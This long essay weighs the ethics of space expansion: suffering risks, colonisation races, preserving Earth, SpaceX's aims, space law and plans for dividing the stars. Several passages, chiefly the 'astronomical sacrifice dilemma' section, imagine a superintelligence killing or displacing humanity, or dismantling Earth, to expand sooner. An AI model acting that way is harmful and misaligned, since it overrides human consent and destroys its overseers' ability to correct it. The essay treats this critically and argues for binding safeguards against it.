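A suffering risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik argues that settling space would probably multiply suffering even if humans kept control and tried to build a good future.

Expansion could cause harm by spreading wild animals. Settlers might terraform planets, making them able to support life from Earth. Many animals produce far more young than can survive, so most die soon after birth, often from hunger, disease or predators. If those short lives contain more suffering than happiness, every new wilderness could make the universe worse. Settlers might create such places because they love nature, without meaning any harm.

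In *The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book about the risks of suffering in space, Peppiatt adds factory farming on other worlds and the deliberate seeding of life on distant planets. Ćirković replies that if people stay on Earth, wild animals will go on suffering there and on any other inhabited planets, and that settlers might even be able to help. Peppiatt doubts that humanity could reliably relieve suffering elsewhere, and staying on Earth at least avoids creating new wildernesses.

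Digital minds could make the numbers far larger. On Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, a single star would hold 10¹⁹ suffering minds even if only one in a million lived in misery, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. They might be characters in simulations, workers that nobody recognised as conscious, or victims of deliberate cruelty. This assumes that software can suffer, which some philosophers deny.

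Tomasik argues in Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* that more computing power means more ability to create suffering, and that no precaution can eliminate the risk. But computing power could also create happiness, so we also have to ask what future minds would do with it.

The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that happiness would probably outweigh suffering. Far more people want happiness for its own sake than want suffering. Evolution may have made intense pain easier to produce than intense pleasure, because one serious injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing while one good meal adds little to them. People who designed new minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. They could also settle space first and spend resources on happiness later, so caring about happiness needn't put them at much of a disadvantage.

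Suppose minds built for happiness produced a thousand times as much wellbeing per unit of energy as the rest of the economy produced suffering. Settlers would need to give them only about a thousandth of their energy for happiness to outweigh suffering. But deliberate cruelty could produce suffering just as efficiently, so the balance would depend heavily on how rare cruelty was.

Factory farming is the strongest counterexample to the argument from what people want. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, but farmers raise billions of them in poor conditions because customers want cheap meat. A future economy could treat digital workers the same way if suffering minds were cheaper to make or did more work. One online commenter put the chance that space settlement from Earth would produce more suffering than happiness at slightly under 50 percent, because it is unclear which would predominate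 in a random collection of minds. Shulman would presumably answer that people won't choose minds at random. That answer is weaker if those who care about a mind's welfare don't control how it lives.

Peppiatt's rule applies even if suffering isn't the likelier outcome. The book argues that we shouldn't now take an irreversible step with a real chance of catastrophe if nobody can reliably prevent the catastrophe and waiting would preserve comparable benefits. Waiting would preserve most of the benefits, since a century's delay puts only a tiny fraction of the galaxies out of reach. But if Tomasik is right that the risk will never be zero, a strict version of the rule that required eliminating the risk could delay settlement forever.

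### Races that reward haste

Shulman's reply also assumes that settlers can put off everything except expansion and still return to their original aims. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes a race in which they might never be able to do so.

In Hanson's model, a small craft called a seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star system, and builds a colony that sends out more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the edge of settlement is

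G = R/(C × A),

where R is the resources the colony has by the time it launches, C is what each seed uses up, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive.

If two seeds from each colony survived on average, some settlers could launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and take the next oases, and their descendants would face the same choice. The process stops only when G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, falls to 1. A colony that launches a million seeds can then expect 999,999 of them to fail.

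Hanson also works out when a colony should launch its seeds. In a simple version of the model, it puts everything into growth until its growth rate falls to the rate at which late seeds lose value, then puts everything into seeds. Settlers who used resources for anything else, such as concert halls, would fall behind, so the people at the frontier would increasingly be those who cared only about getting ahead, even if hardly anyone had felt that way at the start.

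Tougher seeds give a large advantage in such a race. If the danger is the same over every light year, making a seed twice as hard to destroy halves the rate of loss, which reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds then achieve as much as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

The model requires settlers with varied or changeable goals, colonies free to act on those goals, a race long enough for selection to work, and no enforceable property rights in empty systems. In an email exchange in March 1998, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, so the regions behind them might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last, but said someone would need to work out a model to be sure.

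Racers moving fast would leave each star too soon to waste most of its light. A journey of 10 light years at half the speed of light would take 20 years, so staying another 20 years at each star would halve the average speed of advance. Even a century is only about one fifty-millionth of the time the Sun has left. Racers could use up the most accessible asteroids and planets, but most of the starlight would be lost only if nobody came later to collect it. Hanson's own model predicts that large amounts of resources would remain behind the edge, with few settlers staying to use them.

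The waste would be far greater if racers could turn matter directly into energy, because launching as many probes as possible at 99 percent of light speed would burn 86 percent of a civilisation's mass. Racers might accept that loss if the extra speed won them enough territory.

*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that how settlers behave will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Agreements could slow the race, but they would be hard to enforce once it had begun. In another 1998 email, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch settlers who had slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

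### When expansion would be worse than staying home

Waste makes expansion less valuable, but not bad. If a race destroyed 99.9999 percent of the value of 10²⁰ stars, the rest would still be worth as much as 10¹⁴ stars. Racing becomes worse than staying home only if it also produces settlers whose lives or treatment of others are bad overall.

If each settled system has the same chance p per century of starting a disaster that spreads, the expected number of system-centuries before the first such disaster is 1/p, however many systems people settle. Settling more systems brings the disaster sooner, but people also accumulate system-centuries faster. If p is one in a trillion, they can expect a trillion system-centuries. If they stayed on Earth for the billion years it remains habitable, they would have at most ten million. On a linear view, expansion would still be about 100,000 times better,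 even though it would almost certainly lead to disaster. Staying on Earth would be better only if the risk at each settlement were above about one in ten million per century and Earth alone would be much safer.

Someone who cares only about Earth would reach the opposite answer. With ten billion settled systems and the same one-in-a-trillion risk, the first disaster would come after about 10,000 years on average. If it could reach Earth, expansion would have cut life here from a possible billion years to a tiny fraction of that.

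War can have either effect. A war that destroys half the settlements halves the number of good lives, and one that kills everyone has the same effect as any other disaster that spreads. Torres also expects settlers to live in constant fear between wars. If that fear made most lives not worth living, each new settlement would add to the harm.

Suffering is the harm most likely to make expansion bad overall. Let h be the happiness in an average system, s the suffering there, and w the weight we give to suffering compared with happiness. The value of N similar systems is

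N × (h − ws).

Settling more systems multiplies the total value of the future but can't change whether it is positive or negative. If a future has 10³⁵ happy people and 10²⁵ miserable ones, and their lives are equally intense, only someone who thinks one miserable life outweighs ten billion happy ones would consider that future bad overall. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, whether the benefits outweigh the suffering depends partly on how much we value creating vast numbers of happy beings. Someone who sees no value in creating them, but thinks it wrong to create miserable ones, has a reason to oppose expansion even if nearly every settler would be happy.

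## Weighing expansion against preserving Earth

People who agree about every danger of expansion can still disagree about whether Earth or the rest of the universe should come first. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis described an early version of this dispute in *The Artilect War* (2005), predicting that humanity would split over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would want to build them and see the spread of such minds through space as humanity's highest purpose. "Terrans" would try to stop the Cosmists because the machines might exterminate everyone. De Garis expected the resulting war to kill billions of people late this century. He sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings.

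The Cosmists and Terrans each combine their answers to two separate questions, whether anyone should build superintelligence and whether settling space matters more than what happens on Earth. Later writers often agree with the Cosmists on one question and are closer to the Terrans on the other.

### Who should go, and when

Bostrom calculates that nearly all potential value lies beyond Earth. Soares agrees, and argues that humanity will need superintelligence to realise most of it. People can hold fewer than ten items in mind at once, so Soares expects a mind that could attend to millions of complex thoughts together to be much better at working out what a good future would contain. A superintelligence could also defend us. If humanity somehow never built one, Soares guesses a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30 percent chance that AI built by aliens would do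 so, and a 20 percent chance that we would keep control of our part of the universe. These guesses are conditional on there being aliens for us to meet, which is far from certain.

Soares nevertheless wants people to wait. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, because they expect a system built with present methods to kill everyone. Soares has separately written that such a system would probably turn the reachable universe into a wasteland, but that giving up superintelligence forever would also be a catastrophe. He hopes that people will one day explore the galaxies with digital minds as friends and partners. This view doesn't fit de Garis's scheme, because it combines the Cosmists' hopes with, for now, the Terrans' policy.

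Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, has moved between the two camps. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes an August 2014 tweet in which Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger program. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk recast the warning and suggested that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still expressed concern about AI safety.

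At other times in 2026, Musk sided with humanity. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports court testimony about his conversation with Larry Page, a founder of Google. According to Musk, Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humans as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. In an interview released on 1 December, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk predicted that there would be millions of times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence. But he wanted people to remain as a backstop because nobody yet knows how robust machine minds are. He most liked the future in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where friendly superintelligences look after people.

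These statements are consistent if success means that machines reach the stars and people survive alongside them, but they differ about a future in which machines go alone. Musk has avoided the choice by predicting that it won't arise. Gizmodo quotes him as expecting that an AI that thinks far enough ahead "will care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars". The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this, because an agent can plan for billions of years without caring about people.

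A future without humans might still be good if the machines that replaced them had experiences worth having. Soares believes that machines can be people, but ranks a universe full of unconscious machinery no higher than an empty one. Someone who would count replacement by machines as a success therefore needs to know what the machines would feel and value, as well as how far they would spread through space.

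### SpaceX's stated purpose

Musk's company, SpaceX, says it wants to go into space both to spread consciousness and to protect humans from extinction. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 20 May before selling shares to the public, includes a mission statement about making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026). In a passage reproduced in Pakaluk's *Read the Prospectus*, SpaceX describes reliance on one planet as "a single point of failure" and says that it doesn't want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs.

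Insuring against extinction requires much less expansion than spreading consciousness does. A few self-sufficient settlements would provide most of the insurance, and each further one would add less, whereas spreading consciousness has no natural stopping point. Insurance is also little reason to hurry, because the natural disasters SpaceX describes occur over millions of years. If one came every hundred million years on average, waiting another century would add a risk of about one in a million.

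Musk's pay depends partly on these ambitions. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), the board granted Musk a billion restricted shares in January, in 15 equal parts. He will receive all of them only if at least a million people live permanently on Mars and SpaceX's market value has reached $7.5 trillion. *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026) describes a further award for building data centres in space that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year". A terawatt is already a rate of energy use, so it is unclear whether 100 terawatts is the total or the amount to add each year.

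The first award requires human settlers, while the second requires only machines. A hundred terawatts is about five times as much power as humanity uses today. SpaceX's filing also refers to a civilisation that harnesses the Sun's full output, which is nearly four trillion times a hundred terawatts.

The awards show what the board wants to reward, but they are weak evidence that any of it will happen. RTÉ's *SpaceX says AI space data centres may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors that settlements and orbital data centres rely on unproven technology. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX*, points out that Musk will have almost complete control of the company even if he never colonises Mars or puts a data centre in orbit.

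### The astronomical sacrifice dilemma

Suppose people build a superintelligence that reliably does what they ask, and they ask it to create as much human value as it can with all the energy in reach. If every possible life counts equally, should it use resources to keep eight billion people alive when it could use them to expand sooner? This is the astronomical sacrifice dilemma, in which the danger comes from an AI that shares its builders' values and acts on everything they imply.

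By Bostrom's estimate, delaying expansion into space by less than a millisecond loses as many potential biological human lives as there are people on Earth. If simulated minds count, a delay of less than a billionth of a billionth of a second loses as many lives. The superintelligence would need longer than that to ask people for their consent.

Longtermists seldom have to choose between expansion and preserving Earth, because future generations normally depend on present ones. Anyone who wants there to be people in a million years has a reason to keep today's people alive. But a superintelligence could raise children from stored embryos or create digital minds, and future generations would then no longer depend on anyone alive now.

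One reply is that the same reasoning would apply to every generation, so each would be sacrificed for a larger one and nobody would enjoy the result. But the reachable universe is finite, so the sacrifices would have to end, and settlers could live well for a long time between them. A total utilitarian could also make just one sacrifice, at the start, when speed matters most.

Rights offer more protection, because people who exist can have a right to life, and failing to create someone violates no one's rights. The builders of a superintelligence may also have special obligations to the people whose planet and labour made it possible. Similarly, parents may not starve one child to afford three more, even if all three would be happy.

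However, many people who believe in rights allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. They might accept violating one person's rights to save a million others. If creating a life counted as much as saving one, expansion would almost immediately involve enough lives to justify an exception. Rights therefore settle the dilemma only if they are absolute, or if failing to create someone is much less serious than letting someone die. A right to life also doesn't determine how much people may keep. An AI could respect it by moving everyone into comfortable shelters and then taking Earth apart, so anyone who objects to that must also claim a right to the planet.

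Another possibility is to limit how far small benefits can add up. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician who is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing the technician at once would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thought we should carry out the rescue however many people were watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what the technician was suffering.

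This principle is less effective against the dilemma than it first appears, because each possible person would miss out on a whole life, which is at least as much as an existing person would lose by dying. Scanlon's comparison protects people alive now only if never existing isn't a loss, or if each future life would contain very little good. The first condition is the person-affecting claim, which proponents of the total view reject, so limits on aggregation can't resolve the dilemma by themselves.

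Moral uncertainty might give someone who finds the total view plausible, but isn't sure of it, a reason to preserve Earth. Giving each moral view influence in proportion to its probability would be safer for people on Earth than comparing the stakes directly, because the total view would nearly always win that comparison. Someone 99 percent confident in the total view would still give 1 percent of the influence to views that forbid killing everyone. That could be enough to protect Earth, while the total view determined what happened to the distant galaxies. But the superintelligence would have to share the uncertainty. If its builders had given it the total view as a final goal, learning that they had doubts would give it no reason to spare Earth.

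The last argument for sparing Earth is that it would take only a tiny share of the universe. By Greenblatt's upper estimate, sparing Earth would delay expansion by three years, which would lose about six parts in ten billion of the reachable stars. That argument is enough for anyone who cares about the share lost, but on the total view the absolute number matters. A three-year delay would lose about 120 billion stars, which could support 10²¹ people at a time by Bostrom's estimate, so a strict total utilitarian would still choose expansion over sparing Earth.

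The small share matters more to builders who are choosing rules in advance. If stars stay useful for ten billion years, a three-year delay removes roughly one billionth of the future's value, counting both lost starlight and lost galaxies. On the total view, a rule against sacrificing people is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by one in a billion. It could easily do that, because builders may have misunderstood what is valuable, and people who survived could notice the mistake. An AI that is allowed to kill everyone for a good enough reason is also extremely dangerous if its judgement is slightly wrong. People who expected the project to kill them would also have strong reason to sabotage it.

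The rule would have to bind the AI even after the AI became certain that its values were right, because the total view would then favour breaking the rule. Total utilitarians who don't expect to be certain themselves therefore have good reason to build in this protection, even though their own theory might later imply that the AI should ignore it.

### Taking apart the Sun

A less drastic conflict could arise if people survived but a superintelligence wanted the Sun. In 2025, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor predicted that at least half the Sun's mass and energy would probably go into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. The Sun is eight light minutes away and contains nearly all the matter within four light years. A computer's maximum speed depends on its total energy, most of which is in its mass, so a civilisation could in principle compute far more with the Sun's matter than with its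 light.

Taylor expects this whether or not future agents coordinate. Rivals would need as many machines as possible to keep up with one another. A united civilisation would be more careful about irreversible decisions, but Taylor thinks it would still go ahead, because it could later turn the machines into something else.

It is doubtful that the Sun could be taken apart within 10,000 years. One commenter estimated that the energy needed to pull it apart equals roughly 20 million years of its output. Heat already inside the Sun would provide about half of that. Supplying the rest in 10,000 years would take about a thousand times the power the Sun gives off now, and a way to get rid of the waste heat. A superintelligence might find a method, but Taylor doesn't describe one.

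Another commenter thought that people would never choose this if they stayed in power. Under even a vaguely democratic government, many would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and have children who did the same. Cultures that kept having children on Earth would also tend to outlast those that didn't. The commenter expected humanity to dismantle the Sun only if something went very wrong, such as a fanatical dictatorship taking control.

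That is a guess about what people will want thousands of years from now, but it fits how most people live today. Someone replied that majorities have often opposed changes that turned out well, such as when cars replaced horses. The comparison is not very persuasive, because people who disliked cars could still walk, but nobody on Earth could opt out of losing the Sun.

A superintelligence could provide an artificial sun that looked and felt the same to people on the ground, using less than a billionth of the Sun's output to light Earth. One participant in the discussion doubted that keeping the real Sun for the sake of people such as the Amish was worth losing 80 trillion stars, the supposed result of a two-year delay. At Ord's rate, with 2 × 10²⁰ stars in reach, the loss would be about 80 billion stars.

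Even that assumes that keeping the Sun would cause a delay. Settlers could use other stars for most of their industry, or take a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which is about the mass of Jupiter and too little for anyone on Earth to notice. They could also have launched their probes long before they were able to take apart an entire star. People who want to keep the Sun and people who want to settle distant galaxies can therefore both have nearly everything they want.

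In the long run, preserving Earth may require changing the Sun, which is slowly growing brighter and will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. Another participant suggested removing two thirds of the Sun's mass, which would turn it into a dim red star that could last for trillions of years, and using mirrors to keep Earth bright. Someone who wanted life on Earth to continue might welcome this, but letting nature take its course would mean letting Earth die.

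### Wilderness and attachment

So far, the case for restraint has depended on what people need or want, but some people think untouched places have value of their own. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that people use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while the economy is growing exponentially.

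They chose an eighth because exponential growth gives little warning before resources run out. An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year doubles every 20 years. Once it used an eighth of the available material, it would use a quarter 20 years later, half after 40 years and all of it after 60. The limit is meant to give people those 60 years to change to an economy that no longer needs more material. Elvis and Milligan calculate that an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore, so growth of 3.5 percent a year would take about 400 years to reach the limit.

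With a superintelligence in charge of industry, the warning could be much shorter. Going from using an eighth to using everything always takes three doublings, so an industry that doubled every year would get there in three years. But a superintelligence could predict the shortage well in advance and wouldn't need decades to adjust. This weakens the argument from warning time, and the case for leaving seven-eighths alone then rests more on the value of wilderness itself.

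The philosopher Richard Routley offered a test of that value in 1973. He imagined the last person on Earth destroying every plant and animal before dying. No other human would be worse off, yet many people feel this would be wrong. We could ask the same about someone who scattered Saturn's rings when nobody would ever see them again. The intuition is probably weaker there, because rings of ice have no interests. Our dislike may also come from imagining ourselves looking at the damage.

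Some people who value lifeless wilderness may only want examples of each kind of landscape to survive. Protecting a small part of space would be enough for them, and settlers could use the rest. Others may value every untouched star system equally, in which case settling a galaxy would destroy something they value at every star. Elvis and Milligan's limit would be a minor concession for someone with a linear goal if it applied only to our solar system, which contains one of 10²⁰ stars. If it applied to all the matter within reach, it would remove seven-eighths of what that person wanted.

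Attachment to particular places is another reason for restraint. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. A couple might refuse to exchange their old house for a better one, or a country might repair a damaged cathedral instead of building a finer one. On this view, we would have reason to keep our Sun even if an artificial one could give exactly the same light. But hardly anyone is attached to a galaxy that has no name, so attachment is a strong reason to preserve Earth and the view from it, and almost no reason to stay out of the rest of the universe.

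### Preferring a smaller future

Some people might oppose expansion because they would rather live in a less crowded universe. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares them with NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), residents who resist new housing near them. Local NIMBYs expect new neighbours to bring noise, crowded parks and blocked views, and cosmic NIMBYs would expect a larger population to make life worse for the people already here. In both cases, the residents have political power and potential newcomers have very little, especially those who don't yet exist and so can't complain.

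The preference has some support in moral philosophy. Derek Parfit pointed out that the total view leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Expansion could produce such a large population, since the supercluster in Bostrom's calculation could hold 10²³ people, ten trillion times as many as a well-populated Earth. On the total view, expansion would therefore be better even if each life there contained only slightly more than a ten-trillionth as much wellbeing as a life on Earth.

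A more populous future wouldn't have to be worse, though. Population growth would disappoint people if many of them wanted a private planet, but a larger civilisation could also produce more art, make faster scientific progress and offer more ways of life. Digital people might be able to edit their own desires and choose pleasures that use few resources, such as mathematics or poetry. There might then be little need to choose between having many people and having happy people.

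Existing people also don't need other galaxies for themselves, since the Milky Way alone contains about 30 stars for each person alive. A reader of the essay concluded that people could satisfy any ordinary wish for wealth and leave almost everything else for others. Anyone who still wanted the other galaxies empty would probably have an aesthetic reason, such as preferring a clean and untouched universe to one full of joy. People might also dislike owning vastly more than everyone else but be unwilling to share.

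On the total view, choosing a small future could lose nearly all of the future's potential value, even without a disaster. But the loss would be slow. People could change their minds after a million years and still reach nearly every galaxy, which would be impossible if they had gone extinct. A small future would also be hard to maintain, since any group that kept growing would eventually make up most of the population, so opponents of expansion would have to persuade or restrain everyone forever.

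Another reader argued that campaigns to slow AI are an early form of cosmic NIMBYism, because AI is the technology most likely to make a vast future possible. The essay's author replied that people can support a pause on AI and still support space exploration, nuclear power and biology. A pause of a few decades would lose a negligible part of the universe, so the reader's worry would be serious only if a temporary pause became a lasting rejection of growth. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt, would share the worry to some extent, since Soares opposes making the halt permanent.

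### What each moral view recommends

The views in the table differ much more about other galaxies than about Earth, and many people hold more than one of them. The answers assume that settlers would have good lives unless otherwise noted.

| Moral view | Preserving Earth | Developing the solar system | Settling other galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Worth little compared with the stars, but builders should protect people as a safeguard | Yes, as a base for expansion | Yes, as many as possible, with safety before speed |
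| Value with a low ceiling | Yes, since Earth could provide most of the possible value | As far as safety and comfort require | Little to gain beyond extra safety |
| Priority to existing people | Yes, for as long as they want to live there | Yes, where it benefits them | No reason to do it for the sake of new people |
| Rights and special obligations | Yes, unless the people who live there agree to give it up | Allowed if it respects everyone's claims | Allowed but not required |
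| Priority to preventing suffering | Only if life there doesn't add too much suffering | Only if it reduces suffering or adds very little | Usually no, unless it would prevent more suffering than it caused |
| Value of wilderness | Yes, with large areas left wild | At most an eighth, on Elvis and Milligan's proposal | Only a small part, if every untouched system matters equally |
| Attachment to existing places | Yes, along with the original Sun | Yes, away from places people love | No objection |
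| Preference for a smaller future | Yes, without crowding | Yes, for a limited population | No, if it would make the average life worse |
| Machine minds as worthy successors | Not essential | Yes, even if only machines do it | Yes, with or without humans |

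## Setting terms for expansion

Most people who disagree about settling other galaxies would still like to keep Earth, so a set of rules might give each side much of what it wants. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an EA Forum post, argues that rivals will compete first for power on Earth, then for the solar system and finally for other stars. Earth's whole economy could not compete with the owner of a Dyson swarm, so rules about claims within the solar system would have to come early. Rules about the first launches to other stars would come next, followed by rules for settlers too far away for anyone at home to stop.

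### What space law says about ownership

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred countries have joined, forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Each country must also authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. But the treaty lets all countries use space freely, and leaves open whether that includes keeping what they dig up.

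The United States interprets space law as allowing private ownership of mined resources. A 2015 law lets American citizens own and sell material they extract from asteroids, and the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, state that extraction is not in itself appropriation. Supporters of this interpretation compare miners to fishing crews, who own their catch without owning the sea. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put mining under an international system, but none of the leading spacefaring countries ratified it.

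The comparison with fishing works only while the amounts taken are small. A company that dismantled Mercury to build a Dyson swarm could argue that it had claimed only the material it removed, and never the planet. The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much anyone may take and doesn't mention collecting sunlight. Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

### The race for the solar system

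In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could lead to a race for resources in space within years. Up to 2025, the number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year a system needed a tenth as much computing power and companies had 2.5 times as much to run them on. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Once AI systems did as much research as people, total research effort would grow far faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, along with explosive industrial growth.

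Governments would have much less time to make decisions. If the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Mines and launchers take time to build however fast research goes, so the race for space might start later than the race in software. Even so, it could start before governments agree on rules.

MacAskill warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that a country could turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority without attacking anyone. If two countries' industries in space both double every year and one starts five years before the other, the leader will have taken 97 percent of the solar system's resources by the time none are left. Even a one-year lead would give it two thirds.

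Countries have rushed to divide unknown territory before. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed how to split the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, without maps or agreement that Columbus had found a new continent. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* imagines that England had given up its parts of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. We would reject that treaty today, because the people who signed it didn't speak for later generations and couldn't have known what they were giving away.

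MacAskill suggests temporary or conditional rules instead of a permanent division. Countries could agree now to limits that would apply only if AI began to improve explosively, or once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. New space laws could make any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, or allow only scientific missions to go there. Governments think rapid expansion too unlikely to discuss seriously, but that could make a clause limiting it easy to add. They may also find it easier to accept limits before they know who will be ahead.

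Major laws could also expire unless governments renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, since one generation had no right to bind the next. In the 1960s, countries set up Intelsat, a satellite communications network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent terms after five years, and the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. If technology advanced ten times faster, a 20-year law would span two centuries' worth of change, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation.

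If a law's lapse leaves expansion unrestricted, anyone who expects to expand fastest has a reason to block renewal. A safer rule would keep the limits in place while countries negotiated new ones, though opponents of expansion could then prolong the talks indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* supports early work on such problems, but finds it less clear how to make a large difference here than in many of the other areas it recommends.

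### Trading Earth for distant galaxies

Suppose preservers care only about keeping Earth and the Sun as they are, and expanders care only about how many stars they can use. Each side values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. If sparing Earth delays expansion by three years, the expanders lose about six of every ten billion stars they could have used.

| Outcome | Value to preservers | Value to expanders |
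|---|---|---|
| Preservers win and nobody expands | 1 | 0 |
| Expanders win and use everything | 0 | 1 |
| A contest with even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Earth reserved, distant galaxies settled | 1 | 0.9999999994 |

Both sides do about twice as well under the deal as in the contest. Splitting everything in half would be much worse, because the preservers have no use for half the galaxies and might find half of Earth worthless.

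Even very strong expanders should accept the deal. Fighting would be better for them only if their chance of winning were above 99.99999994 percent. But if the preservers have no way to stop them, the expanders could take everything the deal offers without agreeing to it.

The expanders could also break their promise. If the preservers have an even chance of winning a contest, they should accept the deal only if they think the expanders are more likely than not to keep it. The expanders have most to gain by cheating at the start, when sparing Earth would delay them, and almost nothing to gain once their probes have left. The preservers therefore need protection most in the first few years, while they may still be strong enough to retaliate. Later, a small penalty could be enough to deter cheating, unless the expanders came to see Earth as a threat.

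Threats can spoil the deal even if everyone keeps their promises. If people can win a larger share by threatening to destroy Earth or sabotage launches, they have a reason to acquire weapons they would otherwise not want. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence that would keep the peace on Earth and prevent extortion in negotiations. A commenter pointed out that the terms would then depend on what happened if talks failed. On Earth, people could keep their existing property, but nobody owns the stars, so space has no similar default. The expanders have the advantage if anyone may launch, but if launches require agreement, the preservers already have what they want and can demand large concessions.

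Some people object to anyone settling other galaxies. Let w be their loss if every galaxy were settled, on a scale where keeping Earth is worth 1. The deal is then worth 1 − w to them and an even contest is worth (1 − w)/2, so they prefer the deal only if w is less than 1. If w is 10, they would want at least 45 percent of the galaxies left empty. The expanders could accept that, since 55 percent for certain is slightly better than an even chance of everything. As w grows, the share left empty approaches half and the expanders' gain disappears. If the objection is mainly to suffering, rules against cruelty might lower w enough to make a better deal possible.

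Two groups of expanders with different plans for the stars also have little to trade, for the same reason that an AI system with a linear goal would demand so much in return for cooperating. They would gain from a deal only by avoiding the damage of a fight.

### Dividing the stars in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, includes a detailed plan for dividing the stars. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* mainly proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together, and the division of space comes later. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team kept the plan's auction of galaxies out of the main text in case it put off policymakers in Washington. The auction appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

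The plan gives everyone a claim to space. One reader estimated the average claim at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. By Ord's count, that would be about two galaxies, or 20 billion stars. People can sell their claims for property on Earth, so someone who doesn't care about space can become rich here while someone else acquires galaxies. The plan gives a tenth of the resources to people who have behaved altruistically. Owners can govern their territory largely as they like, but slavery and torture are banned everywhere.

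The supplement also considers making people wait before they can sell. Another option is to release a tenth of the resources now, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium and so on. If each date were ten times later than the last, the seventh share would come after ten million years, when only about 0.2 percent of the galaxies would have moved out of reach, and the ninth after a billion years, when about a fifth would have.

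*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that free trade in claims would turn present wealth into permanent control of space. Energy can extend life, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one. The post compares the plan with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the state gave people shares in its companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few buyers ended up in control. It also argues that people who expect the division to become permanent will grab as much as they can beforehand and resist safety measures that slow them down. The supplement itself warns against such jockeying.

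The post's preferred option is to ban the sale of claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs. Alternatively, people could allocate everything within 1,000 light years first and decide on each further shell later. The nearest 1,000 light years contain roughly ten million stars, or about one for every 800 people. Allocating the more than 16 million shells at one per century would take over a billion years, and the outermost would move out of reach before they were allocated. Larger shells would avoid this problem. A commenter raised the concern that people might copy themselves to win a larger share of later rounds, and the post's author suggested counting all of a person's copies as one owner.

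It's unclear how concentrated ownership would become. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement doubted there would be enough money on Earth to buy most people's claims. If all the world's private wealth, roughly $500 trillion, were spent on 20 billion galaxies, the average price would be $25,000. At that price, someone with $100 billion could buy four million galaxies, only 0.02 percent of the total. But owners who saw no use for a galaxy might accept far less, and early buyers could use what their first galaxies produced to buy more.

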